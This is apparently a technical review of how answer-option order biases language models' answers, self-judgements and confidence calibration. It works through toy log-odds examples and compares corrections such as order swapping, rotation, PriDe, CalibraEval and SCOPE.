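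When grading stories, Qwen3.5-27B chose the last position 24.3% of the time and the first 17.4%. It also chose the last position more often than the first on the other three datasets, although on one of them its choices were not significantly uneven. When answering questions about videos, the same model tended to choose B and C. Its preference therefore isn't the same in every task, but we can't tell from this comparison what changed it, because Xu and colleagues had switched off the model's reasoning and the tasks differ in many other ways.

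The direction of the bias also differed among the other judges. With the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position and Gemma-3-27B the last. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even overall, although its choice had depended on position for 24% of the summary pairs in the other study.

Even within one task, a model's sensitivity to order depends on which part of the prompt is reordered. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten frontier models to classify the sentiment of film reviews on a five-step scale. Reversing the numbers attached to the scale changed 10.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and 14.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Moving the worked examples changed 61.5% of Claude's answers but only 13.5% of Gemini's. These were all first answers. If order sensitivity varies this much among them, a single measurement is unlikely to predict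 how sensitive a model will be when it evaluates its own answers.

### Avoiding the last option

If both passes share a preference, it is most likely avoidance of the last option. In 21 of the video study's 22 combinations, judges picked the last option less often than it was correct. This shortfall remained in the strongest models, whereas the preference for A disappeared. On Video-Holmes it was 1.58 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.60 for Muse, and on EgoSchema it was 4.60 for Muse.

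Some results on first answers look similar. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions in a test of teaching knowledge and found that some models chose D too rarely. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and nearly all the models put the correct answer at D too rarely. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, Gemini models at B or C, and Llama models at A.

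When Tang and colleagues removed the letters, the correct answers shifted towards the first position, another case where changing the format changed a model's preference. The letters had apparently suppressed a preference for putting the correct answer first.

The avoidance of the last option in the video study may also have come partly from the candidate answers. If Qwen3.5-27B favoured B and C, it probably supplied too few answers from the end of the list as well as too few A's. The study corrects the strongest judges' A-lift for the mix of answers in the pool but reports no similar correction for the last option.

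Not all models avoid the end of a list, either. Several of Xu and colleagues' graders favoured the last option, and Claude Haiku 4.5 overwhelmingly favoured the second of two summaries. Avoiding the last option may be common when the options are lettered answers to a question, but models don't do it with lists in general.

The evidence therefore leans against the claim that a model has the same preference in both passes, mainly because preferences change so readily with the task and format. However, no experiment here measured one model's preference for every slot in both passes on the same questions, so the evidence doesn't directly refute the claim.

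### Does the second pass endorse what order produced?

GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse both appeared biased away from A because Qwen3.5-27B's candidate answers included too few A's. Both judges mildly preferred A themselves, but not enough to make up for the shortage. On Video-Holmes, Muse picked A 0.88 points less often than A was correct, but 0.54 points more often than A appeared in the candidate pool. When Muse answered without candidates, its A-lift was +1.15.

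The effect is only a point or two, and the strong judges' A-lifts are not statistically distinguishable from zero. InternVL3 also picked A too rarely compared with the pool, so the candidates don't explain every shortfall. Still, the result shows how one model's slot preference can show up in another's choices even if the second model doesn't share it.

A judge that repeats the most common candidate passes on even more of the bias in the first answers. On TempCompass, Qwen3.5-27B agreed with the most common of its own eight answers on 95.1% of questions. This figure overstates how readily it endorses its own choices, because it includes questions where all eight answers were the same. The judge may also have agreed because it watched the video again and came to the same conclusion. But its accuracy was only 0.9 points above the majority vote, so watching again added little accuracy.

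A majority vote doesn't remove an order effect, because all eight samples are drawn with the options in the same order. In one rotated version of the radiator question, the wrong option at A had a probability of 0.68 and "heat" had 0.32. If a model drew eight independent answers with these probabilities, the wrong option would win an outright majority 77% of the time and "heat" 7% of the time, with a tie in the remaining 16%. When the wrong option won, a judge that followed the majority would endorse a mistake caused by the order, even if it had no position bias of its own.

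*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also found that models have a strong tendency to follow the majority of the answers they see. This tendency weakened considerably when the model first reflected on the candidate answers.

Models can also endorse their own mistakes without knowing which answer was most common. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small open models solved each mathematics and science problem four times. A judge then checked the distinct solutions without knowing how many times each answer had appeared. When the solver was its own judge, accuracy was 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points lower than with a simple majority vote on the three benchmarks. With a stronger judge and the same prompt, it was 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points higher than with the vote. The solvers judged their own reasoning sound roughly ten times as often as the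 independent judge did.

This approval doesn't depend on a label naming the author. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged 1,200 answers to questions about medical images, with the source of each answer hidden. They tended to accept their own answers more readily than other models', and on average this tendency was stronger for wrong answers. The likely cause is the content of the answers, since whatever led a model to make a mistake may also lead it to accept that mistake when judging.

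The evidence therefore best supports reading "inherit" as endorsement. These studies show that models often endorse their own errors, but none shows that they endorse errors caused by option order. Such errors might be easier to catch. A pointwise judge given "electrical" without the list that led the model to choose it might assign it a low P(True). But a judge given the same options in the same order, as in the video study, is subject to the same influence again.

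To separate these cases, an experimenter could have a model answer each question under several option orders, keep the answers that change with the order, and then have the same model judge each one three times: alone, with the original list, and with a reordered list. If approval were high only with the original list, option order would have affected the judging too. If approval were equally high in all three conditions, the model would be endorsing its earlier choice regardless of how the options were shown. Shuffling the option letters separately from the positions would show whether the letter or the position caused the original mistake.

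## How would an order effect distort confidence?

A model influenced by the order of the options can also report the wrong confidence in its answers. The size and direction of the error depend on how much the model knows about the question and where its answer appears among the options it is judging. The simple example below illustrates this with invented numbers.

A question has two options, one of them right. In each pass, the model gives the option in the first slot a probability p, where

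log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = e + b

The left side is the log-odds of p, which is 0 at 50% and rises as p approaches 100%. On the right, e is the model's evidence for the first option over the second, and b is its preference for the first slot, whether because of the slot's position or its label. The model picks the more probable option. In the second pass, it sees both options again and reports the probability of the one it picked.

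The example assumes that the evidence is sound, so the model would be perfectly calibrated without a slot preference. It also assumes that the right answer appears first half the time.

### When the model has no evidence

Suppose e is 0 and b is 0.8. The model assigns a 69% probability to whichever answer comes first and always picks it, so it is right half the time. Its confidence in the second pass depends on whether the order or the preference changes between passes.

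| Second pass | Confidence in the picked answer | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, same preference | 69% | 69% | 50% | 0.19 |
| Same order, opposite preference (b = −0.8) | 31% | 31% | 50% | 0.19 |
| Random order, same preference | 69% or 31% | 50% | 50% | 0.19 |

With the opposite preference, the model gives its own answers low confidence. Replacing those answers with the other option would leave accuracy at 50%, even though the low confidence looks like good checking.

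Shuffling the options between passes makes average confidence match accuracy, but each reported confidence is still wrong by 19 points. ECE therefore stays the same, and a researcher who compared only the averages would miss the problem. Averaging both orders for each question would give the correct 50%.

### When the model has some evidence

The next table keeps b at 0.8 and varies the strength of the evidence for the better-supported option.

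| Evidence | Better-supported option first | Better-supported option second | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | picks it, 79% confident, 62% right | picks the other, 57% confident, 38% right | 0.18 |
| 2 | picks it, 94% confident, 88% right | picks it, 77% confident, 88% right | 0.09 |
| 4 | picks it, 99% confident, 98% right | picks it, 96% confident, 98% right | 0.02 |

The preference changes the answer only when the evidence is weaker than 0.8, and the model is overconfident on those questions. With stronger evidence, it picks the same option in both orders but is overconfident in one order and underconfident in the other. When the evidence is 2, these errors nearly cancel, and average confidence is 86% while accuracy is 88%.

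The two small Qwen3 models that Khan and colleagues tested show the same dependence on evidence. The smaller model gave different answers in 72% of pairs of orders when the two most likely options were almost tied, and in none when the margin between them was widest. For the larger model, the figures were 70% and 2%. Part of this pattern follows from the method, because the margins came from the same outputs as the answers.

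### Is the model realistic?

The slot preference b has the same function as the place bonus in Davidson and colleagues' model of self-recognition, but the curve is slightly different. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this log-odds equation for language models that compare two replies. The equation comes from a 1977 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into scores.

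In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a separate position term for each judge on 65,208 judgements from four datasets. These terms reduced prediction error on unseen questions by 14% to 23%.

Their paper also helps show whether 0.8 is a reasonable value. When two replies are equally good, a judge with preference b picks the first more often than the second by tanh(b ÷ 2), which is 38 percentage points when b is 0.8. The table shows how much more often each of five judges picked its preferred slot than the other, and the b that would produce that difference if all the replies were equally good.

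| Judge | Difference between slots (points) | Implied b |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 13 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 63 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 98 | 4.8 |

Many pairs had a clear winner, so position mattered less, and the judges' true position preferences are probably larger than measured. A b of 0.8 is therefore plausible for a weak or medium judge but high for the best judges in this group. The judges were comparing other models' replies, and their preferences could differ when they evaluate their own.

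*BayesBench* (2026) instead assumes that each position adds a fixed amount to the probability itself. A fixed shift would move a 95% answer as far as a 50% one, and a large enough shift would take the 95% answer past 100%. The assumption also fits poorly with the finding that order matters most when a model is unsure.

A single b for each model is still a simplification. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a model built to make decisions rather than to chat, on pairs of items from two political science studies. Reversing the order changed 8.8% of its choices in one study and 8.5% in the other, but it leaned towards the second item in the first study and had almost no overall lean in the second study. An average b near zero can therefore hide a preference for the first item on some questions and the second item on others.

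### When does the ranking of answers suffer?

An order effect can damage calibration without affecting AUROC. Suppose the evidence favors half of a model's answers over their alternatives by 1, so 73% of them are right. For the other half, the evidence favors neither option, and 50% are right. The second pass shows each answer beside its alternative, and b is again 0.8.

| How the second pass shows the answer | Confidence, evidence of 1 | Confidence, no evidence | ECE | AUROC |
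|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either slot, no slot preference | 73% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Always first | 86% | 69% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| First or second at random | 86% or 55% | 69% or 31% | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Same list and order from which the model picked it | 86% or 55% | 69% | 0.17 | 0.50 |

When the answer always comes first, its log-odds rise by 0.8 every time. This makes every confidence too high but doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays at 0.62. A P(True) prompt that always lists "True" at A could have this effect, and so could Cao and colleagues' method if its prompts always list the assessed answer first.

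*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* gives an example of calibration changing while the ranking stays the same, although it doesn't involve order effects. The study rescaled the confidence that Qwen3-14B stated on trivia questions without changing how the scores ranked. ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013, and AUROC stayed at 0.825.

An experiment that reports only a ranking score can't detect this uniform shift. For example, Ren and colleagues' test of answer order reported accuracy and AUROC, neither of which would have changed. The shift still affects a system that withholds answers below a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 60%, the unbiased model in the table withholds its coin-flip answers, while the model that always sees its answer first releases them all.

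In the third row, the shift depends on the slot the answer lands in. Some 50-50 answers get 69% while some well-supported answers get only 55%, so AUROC also falls. The shift can reverse the ranking of two answers only if their evidence differs by less than 2b, which is 1.6 here. A slot preference therefore harms the ranking more when the answers are about equally uncertain.

The last row has the lowest AUROC, although the model picks just as many right answers as before. When the evidence is 1, the model picks the better option in either slot, so half of these picks are in the slot it disfavours. When there is no evidence, it always picks the first slot and gives it 69%. These guesses, which are right half the time, therefore rank above half of the well-supported answers, and the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The problem doesn't show up in the model's accuracy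 because the preference never overrides the evidence.

### Why agreement between passes can mislead

Position bias alone can make a model give the same answer twice, which people often take as a good sign. If the model has no evidence and always picks the first slot, two passes in the same order will agree on every question and be right on half. If the second pass reverses the order, the two passes will never agree.

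Random sampling weakens this effect. If the model samples one answer with 69% probability and the other with 31%, two passes agree 57% of the time when the order stays the same and 43% of the time when it is reversed.

Repeating a request in the same order can miss much of a model's inconsistency. When *JEV versus LLMs* repeated 493 identical requests, Jev changed its choice of winner only 1.4% of the time. Reversing the order changed about six times as many choices.

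Eight matching answers may be only weak evidence that a model is right. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) asked two versions of Jev each question eight times in the original order. When all eight answers matched, they were right only 54% to 55% of the time, and 38% to 39% of all questions got the same wrong answer every time. Jev's choices varied substantially more across eight reordered requests.

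Some of the repeated errors may come from a consistent false belief rather than from option order. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the difficult science questions in GPQA for every person who ran the test. To check whether position contributed, the study shuffled the options of 48 questions and sampled 50 answers in each order. The content of the answers changed with the order, so some of the apparent certainty came from position.

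Random variation can also look like an order effect. In the *Jev-Style* study, GLM-5.3-Flash lost 42.1% of its initially correct answers over repeated requests in a fixed order, and reordering added only 5.9 points. Measuring the effect of order therefore requires several samples in each order.

### A strong slot preference in practice

The illustration describes probabilities read directly from the model. Khan and colleagues also measured confidence this way, using the highest probability among the four option letters. Their compressed versions of Qwen3-0.6B show how confidence changes as a slot preference grows.

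| Weights | Most common choice | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (uncompressed) | D, 40% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| 4-bit | A, 78% | 68.3% | 35.1% | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| 3-bit | A, 87% | 76.7% | 25.4% | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The 3-bit model closely resembles the case with no evidence. Its accuracy is about what guessing among four options would give, it nearly always picks A, and its confidence does not predict whether it is right. If all four options had equal support, setting b to about 2.3 would produce the model's average confidence of 77%.

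The 4-bit model was less accurate than the original but no less confident. Both ECE and AUROC got worse, as in the last row of the earlier table. Even on the questions where the uncompressed model had the widest margin, the 4-bit model gave different answers in 51% of pairs of orders. This also follows from the illustration, since a larger b can override stronger evidence.

Compression also damages the model's knowledge, so the slot preference explains a good part of the decline but not all of it. When Khan and colleagues averaged the 4-bit model's probabilities over four orders, accuracy rose to about 48% and AUROC to 0.658, so much of the evidence was still in those probabilities.

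When uncompressed, the larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, had only a mild overall slot preference, choosing A 29% of the time, yet its average confidence was 91.4% and its accuracy 67.4%. Its ECE of 0.240 was higher than the smaller model's. A weak overall slot preference therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration. The model may be overconfident for other reasons, or its preferences may vary between questions and cancel out in the total.

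### How far does stated confidence move?

Many systems ask a model to state its confidence as a number instead of reading it from token probabilities. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* measured how much that number changes with the order of the options. Qwen3-14B answered 1,502 MMLU questions on knowledge subjects, each in four rotated orders that put the right option once in each position. It answered five times in each order, reasoning first and then giving an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.

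Its measure of the order effect is the variation between orders beyond what chance would produce:

σ_order = √(average over questions of max(V − w ÷ 5, 0))

Here V is the variance of the average confidences in the four orders, and w is the variance among answers given in the same order. A σ_order of 0.05 means confidence typically moves about 5 points when only the order changes.

The study compared four sources of confidence. The first was the number the original model stated. The second was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it answers and estimates whether the answer will be right. The third was a version of the model retrained to state the probe's score, and the fourth was a version retrained to state the share of its sampled answers to a question that were right.

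| Source | σ_order, MMLU | σ_order, MMLU-Pro | ECE, MMLU | AUROC, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.729 |
| Probe | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.857 |
| Retrained on share of right samples | 0.072 | 0.085 | 0.109 | 0.783 |
| Retrained on probe scores | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.854 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder exam with ten options per question, and the study showed those options in two orders. Ministral-3-8B produced the same pattern on MMLU, with a σ_order of 0.011 for its stated confidence and 0.037 for its probe.

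The original model's stated confidence changed least with order, but it was not the best guide to accuracy. It was close to 0.9 for almost every answer, so it could not change much. Chance variation was larger than the order effect for every source. For example, when the original model answered repeatedly in the same order, its stated confidence had a standard deviation of 0.042.

In percentage points, these movements are much smaller than those in the illustration. With a b of 0.8 and an evidence of 1, confidence swings between 86% and 55%, which is 15 points either side of the average. Near 90%, a movement of 1.8 points changes the log-odds by only about 0.2, while the probe's 5.1 points changes them by about 0.6, which is closer to the illustration's 0.8.

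σ_order can be low even when the model strongly prefers one slot, because it is based on confidence in whichever answer the model chose. In the case with no evidence, the model picks a different answer in each order and reports 69% both times, so σ_order would be zero even though order determines every answer. Measuring confidence in one fixed answer as it moves between slots would avoid this problem.

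The study also looked separately at questions where the most common answer changed with the order. On these, the original model's average stated confidence was 84.8%, but only 42.0% of its answers were right. On questions where it gave the same right answer in every order, its average stated confidence was 93.8%. Its stated confidence therefore fell by only 9 points despite a large drop in reliability. The probe's estimate fell much more, from 90.9% to 57.3%.

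The 43-point gap between confidence and accuracy is more than twice the 19 points in the illustration. A slot preference could produce 85% confidence between two equally supported options if b were about 1.7, but general overconfidence is a simpler explanation, because the model states about 90% almost regardless of the question. The group also doesn't measure only order effects, because with five answers in each order, the most common one can change by chance when the model is unsure.

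### What happens when there are more options?

The number of options in a list also affects confidence. In *Self-Ensemble*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on QASC, a set of science questions. They asked each question with two, four, six and eight options, and each longer list contained all the options from the shorter ones. Average accuracy fell from 89.9% with two options to 66.8% with eight.

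As the lists grew, the models gave lower probabilities to their right answers and higher probabilities to their wrong ones, which Xu and colleagues call confidence distortion. They plot how often confidence exceeded each threshold, but do not report expected calibration error (ECE).

Adding options can lower confidence in right answers without distorting it. If the evidence favors one option over each of the others by 2, the log-odds model gives that option 88% when there are two options, 71% when there are four and 51% when there are eight. Accuracy should fall too, so confidence could remain well calibrated.

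The higher confidence in wrong answers is harder to explain, because adding options should leave less probability for each one. One possible cause is that the curves compare different questions. The models got about 10% of the questions wrong with two options and 33% wrong with eight, and the additional errors may involve especially tempting options.

Slot preferences may also contribute. In the paper's example, LLaMA-3-8B answered the question "A vehicle causes?" correctly with air pollution when it had four options, but chose negative feedback when it had eight. Air pollution had moved from B to H, the last place, and negative feedback from D to A. Either the longer list or the new order could have changed the answer.

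The proposed fix randomly splits a long list of options into smaller groups, asks the model about each group separately, and averages each option's probability over many splits. On QASC, 20 splits into groups of four raised LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy from 73.2% to 80.7%, and the other two models each gained more than 8 points. Confidence also rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones.

Confidence in right answers rose partly because the probabilities in each group of four add up to 100%, so the averages for all eight options add up to 200%, and Xu and colleagues describe no step that rescales them. This can't explain why confidence in wrong answers fell. Random splitting also changes the options' order and letters, so the method both shortens the lists and averages over orders. Shuffling all eight options without splitting them would show how much of the improvement comes from order alone.

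## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

Most corrections for order effects ask the model the same question again with the options rearranged, which requires extra model calls. Methods that need fewer calls estimate the model's preference for certain positions from a small set of questions, then correct for it in the rest. Both approaches reduce order effects, but they usually raise accuracy by only a few points.

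### Swapping a pair

Two answers have only two possible orders, so two calls cover both. A simple rule is to keep a verdict only if the same answer wins both times.

Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped can discard most of a weak judge's verdicts. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare ChatGPT's and Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 questions. Although the prompt included an instruction not to let order affect the decision, reversing the order changed 46.3% of GPT-4's verdicts and 82.5% of ChatGPT's. The rule would therefore have kept only 14 of ChatGPT's 80 verdicts.

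Wang and colleagues instead averaged each answer's scores over the two orders. Their results include six evaluations in one order and three in each order, which cost the same ($6.38 with GPT-4). Balancing the orders raised agreement with the human majority from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4, a gain of one question, and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT, a gain of two or three. With the original prompt, agreement was 52.7% for GPT-4 and 44.4% for ChatGPT. Most of the improvement over that prompt came from having the judge write an explanation before scoring and from averaging several attempts.

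Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, use a knockout tournament to choose among eight solutions to a problem. In each match, five prompts compare two solutions on different aspects, such as logical soundness. Each prompt is run twice, with the order of the solutions swapped. If the two runs disagree, that prompt's verdict is assigned at random according to the main text, but discarded according to the appendix.

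The appendix also gives the share of comparisons won by the first solution before any correction. Without position bias, this would be 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, and GPT-5-mini judged the other two models' solutions.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions | GPT-5.2's solutions | Qwen3-8B's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 43% | 32% | 47% |
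| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 49% | 35% | 68% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard multiple choice) | 48% | 33% | 54% |
| Completing a legal chess move | 49% | 35% | 46% |
| Choosing a good chess move | 44% | 36% | 46% |

GPT-5-mini clearly favoured the second solution when it judged GPT-5.2's work. If the figures count both orders of every pair and the judge always made a choice, a first-slot rate of 32% means that it chose whichever solution came second in both orders for at least 36% of pairs. On HMMT, the same judge favoured the second of GPT-5.2's solutions but the first of Qwen3-8B's, so its slot preference depended on which solutions it was judging.

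The tournament takes 70 calls to compare eight solutions, because each of its seven matches uses five prompts in two orders. These calls run over three successive rounds. Judging each solution alone on the same five aspects takes 40 calls, which can all run at once. Each tournament prompt also contains two solutions, so the tournament can use up to about four times as many input tokens.

### Rotations and full permutations

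With more than two options, testing every order quickly becomes impractical. Rotating the list requires far fewer orders. For four options, they are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC.

| Options (k) | Calls for all rotations (k) | Calls for all orders (k!) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 120 |
| 8 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,628,800 |

Rotation puts every option in every slot once, but it mostly preserves which option follows which. To measure the remaining order sensitivity, Khan and colleagues averaged results over the four rotations of a list and did the same for the reversed list. The two averages gave different answers on 19% of questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 15% for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 42% and 28% for single orders. Rotation therefore removed about half of the order sensitivity in these models.

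An alternative that needs fewer calls uses two, one with the options in a given order and one with that order reversed. Ok and colleagues show that this removes only some position preferences. With four options, reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels exactly, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains in full. If the model is biased only toward A, part of the preference remains, because the options shown at A and D each get the benefit of position A in one of the two calls, while those at B and C never do.

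### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Two common ways of averaging confidence over answer orders give different results. In the log-odds model of slot preference, suppose the evidence for the better option is e = 1 and the preference for the first slot is b = 1. Without the slot preference, the model would be 73% confident in the better option.

- With the better option first, its log-odds are 1 + 1 = 2, and its probability is 0.88.
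- With the better option second, its log-odds are 1 − 1 = 0, and its probability is 0.50.
- Averaging the probabilities gives (0.88 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.69.
- Averaging the log-odds gives (2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1, which converts back to 0.73.

Averaging probabilities selects the right option here but gives it too low a probability. The error grows with the position preference, b. If b is 3, the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, which average to 0.55, while averaging the log-odds still gives 0.73.

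Neither average is exact if the position preference shifts the log-odds by different amounts in the two orders. Suppose a model with no position preference would choose the better option with probability 0.73. If the preference adds 1 to that option's log-odds when it comes first but subtracts only 0.4 when it comes second, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.65. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.76, and averaging the log-odds gives 0.79, so both are too high.

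A slot preference may also not be additive. A model might pick the first slot regardless of content 30% of the time, and otherwise give the better option its correct probability of 0.73. The better option then gets 0.81 when it is first and 0.51 when it is second. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.66, and averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.68, both below the correct 0.73.

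The choice between averaging probabilities, averaging log-probabilities and taking a majority vote matters little for accuracy in practice. Khan and colleagues found differences of about half a point or less on the 4-bit versions of their models. Averaging log-probabilities left the fewest answers that depended on order.

They measured calibration only for averaged probabilities. The table compares one order with the average of four rotations.

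| Model and weights | ECE, one order | ECE, four orders | AUROC, one order | AUROC, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16-bit | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 0.332 | 0.087 | 0.560 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16-bit | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.777 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 0.284 | 0.086 | 0.750 | 0.782 |

Calibration improved greatly, while ranking improved modestly except in the 4-bit version of the smaller model. Averaging lowered confidence and raised accuracy, which closed the gap between them. For the 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B, average confidence fell by 9.7 points and accuracy rose by 5.3. Some of the fall in confidence would improve calibration in any overconfident model, whatever the cause of its overconfidence. With 4-bit weights, the same model became underconfident, with average confidence of 39.1% and accuracy of 47.7%, as expected from the arithmetic for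 a strong slot preference.

### Estimating the preference once

PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues built in 2023, avoids rotating every question. It has four steps.

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in all k rotations.
2. For each letter, average the log of its probability over the rotations. Every option has appeared at every letter once, so the content contributes equally to all the letters, and any remaining difference is a preference for the letter or its position.
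3. Convert these averages to probabilities that add up to one, and average them over the sampled questions. The result is the prior.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale.

The correction in the last step is:

corrected probability of an option ∝ observed probability of its letter ÷ prior of that letter

With e = 1 and b = 1, A gets 0.88 in one order and 0.50 in the other. Its average log-odds are 1, so the prior is 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. For a new question where A gets 0.88 and B gets 0.12, dividing by the prior gives 1.21 and 0.44. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives A the correct probability, 0.73.

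For 1,000 four-option questions, PriDe needs 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 calls, compared with 4,000 for rotation and 24,000 for all orders. PriDe doesn't need an answer key. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated prior stayed stable when they used between 2% and 20% of the questions. It also transferred reasonably well between subjects, although accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence.

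Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with the two-call reversal method on up to 41 open models, using benchmarks with at least three options. The first column of numbers gives the gap between the best and worst letters when the correct answer moves through every letter. The last column gives the change in the share of questions that got the same wrong answer in every rotation.

| Correction | Accuracy gap (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in consistently wrong answers (points) |
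|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and reversal reduced the gap by similar amounts, but in different ways. Reversal cut the number of questions whose answers depended on order by about a third. PriDe barely changed that number, because it made 3.5% of questions stable but another 2.7% unstable. It mainly made the remaining changes less concentrated on the model's preferred letter. PriDe corrects every question for the same average preference, so it can't correct for preferences that vary between questions.

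A prior estimated on one set of solutions can worsen position bias on another. In the tournaments, GPT-5-mini tended to favour the second slot when judging GPT-5.2's mathematics solutions, so dividing by a prior estimated on them would shift its judgments towards the first. On Qwen3-8B's HMMT solutions, it already tended to favour the first slot, so the same correction would increase that bias.

### Correcting judges with CalibraEval

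In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to judges that compare two responses. They argue that PriDe's assumption that a slot preference combines with the evidence by simple multiplication may not hold. They instead learn a curve, g, that converts the observed probability of A into a corrected one. The curve never falls, so a higher observed probability can't produce a lower corrected one.

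To fit the curve, they ask about each pair in three layouts. The first lists response 1 as A and response 2 as B. The second reverses the lines but leaves each response with its letter. The third has A first again but exchanges the two responses. If s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities of A in these layouts, the method minimises the sum over all pairs of:

[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

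The first term is small when the judge favours the same response after the exchange. The second is small when the order of the lines makes no difference. The third rewards a clear preference, because otherwise the curve could keep the first two small by returning 0.5 for everything. The weight λ was 0.5 in the experiments.

The main experiments used three calls for every pair. Fitting the curve on only 10% of the pairs preserved most of the benefit for ChatGPT and would reduce the average to 1.2 calls per pair.

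The table shows how consistent the judges' verdicts are across layouts, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 100 is perfect agreement) and averaged over three benchmarks. The second column of numbers gives results for an older method, which estimates the preference from prompts where "N/A" replaces the responses.

| Judge | No correction | "N/A" prompts | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
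| Llama 3 8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

CalibraEval did best for every judge, but it gained only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and left the weaker judges very inconsistent. On RewardBench, it raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 65.3% to 67.1%, compared with 66.4% for PriDe.

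The gains are modest partly because, with two responses, PriDe and CalibraEval change verdicts only by moving the probability cut-off above which A wins. If a judge gives A the same probability on two pairs, on one because of the evidence and on the other because of A's position, no cut-off can separate the pairs, but asking the judge about each pair in both orders can.

### Measuring preference with empty prompts

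Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, measure a model's position preference by asking it thousands of times to choose among meaningless options and counting how often it picks each position. They then place a benchmark's correct answers in each position in inverse proportion to how often the model picked it. They also remove the option labels and tend to place the most similar wrong option far from the right one.

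Suppose a model picks the four answer positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. SCOPE would put the correct answer in those positions 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time, so a model guessing only by position would be right on 19.2% of questions. If the correct answers were spread evenly, it would be right on 25%, the same as an unbiased guesser. SCOPE therefore goes beyond removing a biased guesser's advantage and lowers its score below chance, which makes scores harder to compare between models.

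In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 500 common-sense questions five times each. With SCOPE, the number it always got right rose from 337 to 398, and the number it always got wrong rose from 34 to 59. The number it got right at least three times barely changed, from 419 to 417. Jeong and colleagues treat consistent answers as evidence of real knowledge or misconceptions. But all five attempts used the same prompt, so a slot preference could also make the answers consistent.

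SCOPE can't correct a model's judgement of its own answers, because using it requires knowing which answer is right before placing it. The empty-prompt measurement could be reused separately, but there is reason for caution because the "N/A" method made all six judges less consistent than no correction did. Li and colleagues also tried random words from the task, which helped three judges and hurt the other three.

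### Extra orders or more precise weights?

People who run a model on their own computers can use their limited resources to ask it with the answers in several orders or to store its weights more precisely. Khan and colleagues compared these options in November 2026. They measured resource use by how much weight data the computer has to read, counting one pass through the 16-bit model as 1.

| Weights and orders | Cost | Accuracy, Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B |
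|---|---|---|---|
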